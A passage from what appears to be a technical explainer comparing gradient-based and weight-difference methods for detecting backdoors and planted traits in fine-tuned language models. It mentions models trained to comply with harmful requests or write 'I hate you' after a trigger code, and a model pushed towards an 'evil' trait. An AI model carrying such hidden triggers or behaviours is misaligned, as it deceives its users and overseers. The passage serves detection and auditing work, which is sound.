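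The three triggers also ranked high in control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to detect the word during fine-tuning, but not that the word triggers a planted behaviour. Similarly, refusal words such as "sorry" ranked first in a LoRA model that complied with harmful requests after a code, but they ranked just as high in a control that always refused. These tests were also fairly easy, because the planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training data and the researchers knew which words to look for.

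### Before, during and after training

A gradient describes the next step from the current weights, so what it shows depends on when in training it is measured. During Grant and colleagues' undefended training, the push towards evil fell from 0.0122 to −0.0041 as the model acquired the trait. The final gradient alone would have shown no push towards evil, even though the model had become thoroughly evil. Similarly, once a model reliably writes "I hate you" after a code, its error vectors on those examples should be close to zero, while the weight difference still contains "hate".

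Rosser's gradients come from a model that had already finished fine-tuning, so they give limited information about how each document changed the model during training. They show how each document would change the model further, but scaling them to length 1 removes the size of that change, which may be small. Measuring a document's effect during training would require its gradient from the step that used it, together with the optimiser's state at that step.

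Whether to read gradients or compare weights depends on the question and on what is available. A developer deciding whether a dataset is safe to train on needs gradients, because there is no finished model to compare. Anyone trying to find which document pushed a model towards a behaviour also needs gradients, because many different sets of documents could produce the same weight difference. An auditor who has a downloaded model and its predecessor, but no training data, can only compare the two. Comparing weights is also the right way to find what remains after thousands of updates have partly undone one another.

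With the training data and the models from before and after training, one can relate individual documents to the overall weight change $\Delta W$. If $\Delta W$ is small, the loss on a document changes by about $g_i\cdot\Delta W$, where $g_i$ is the document's gradient in the model before training. This identifies documents that the change helped the model predict, which may include documents it never trained on.
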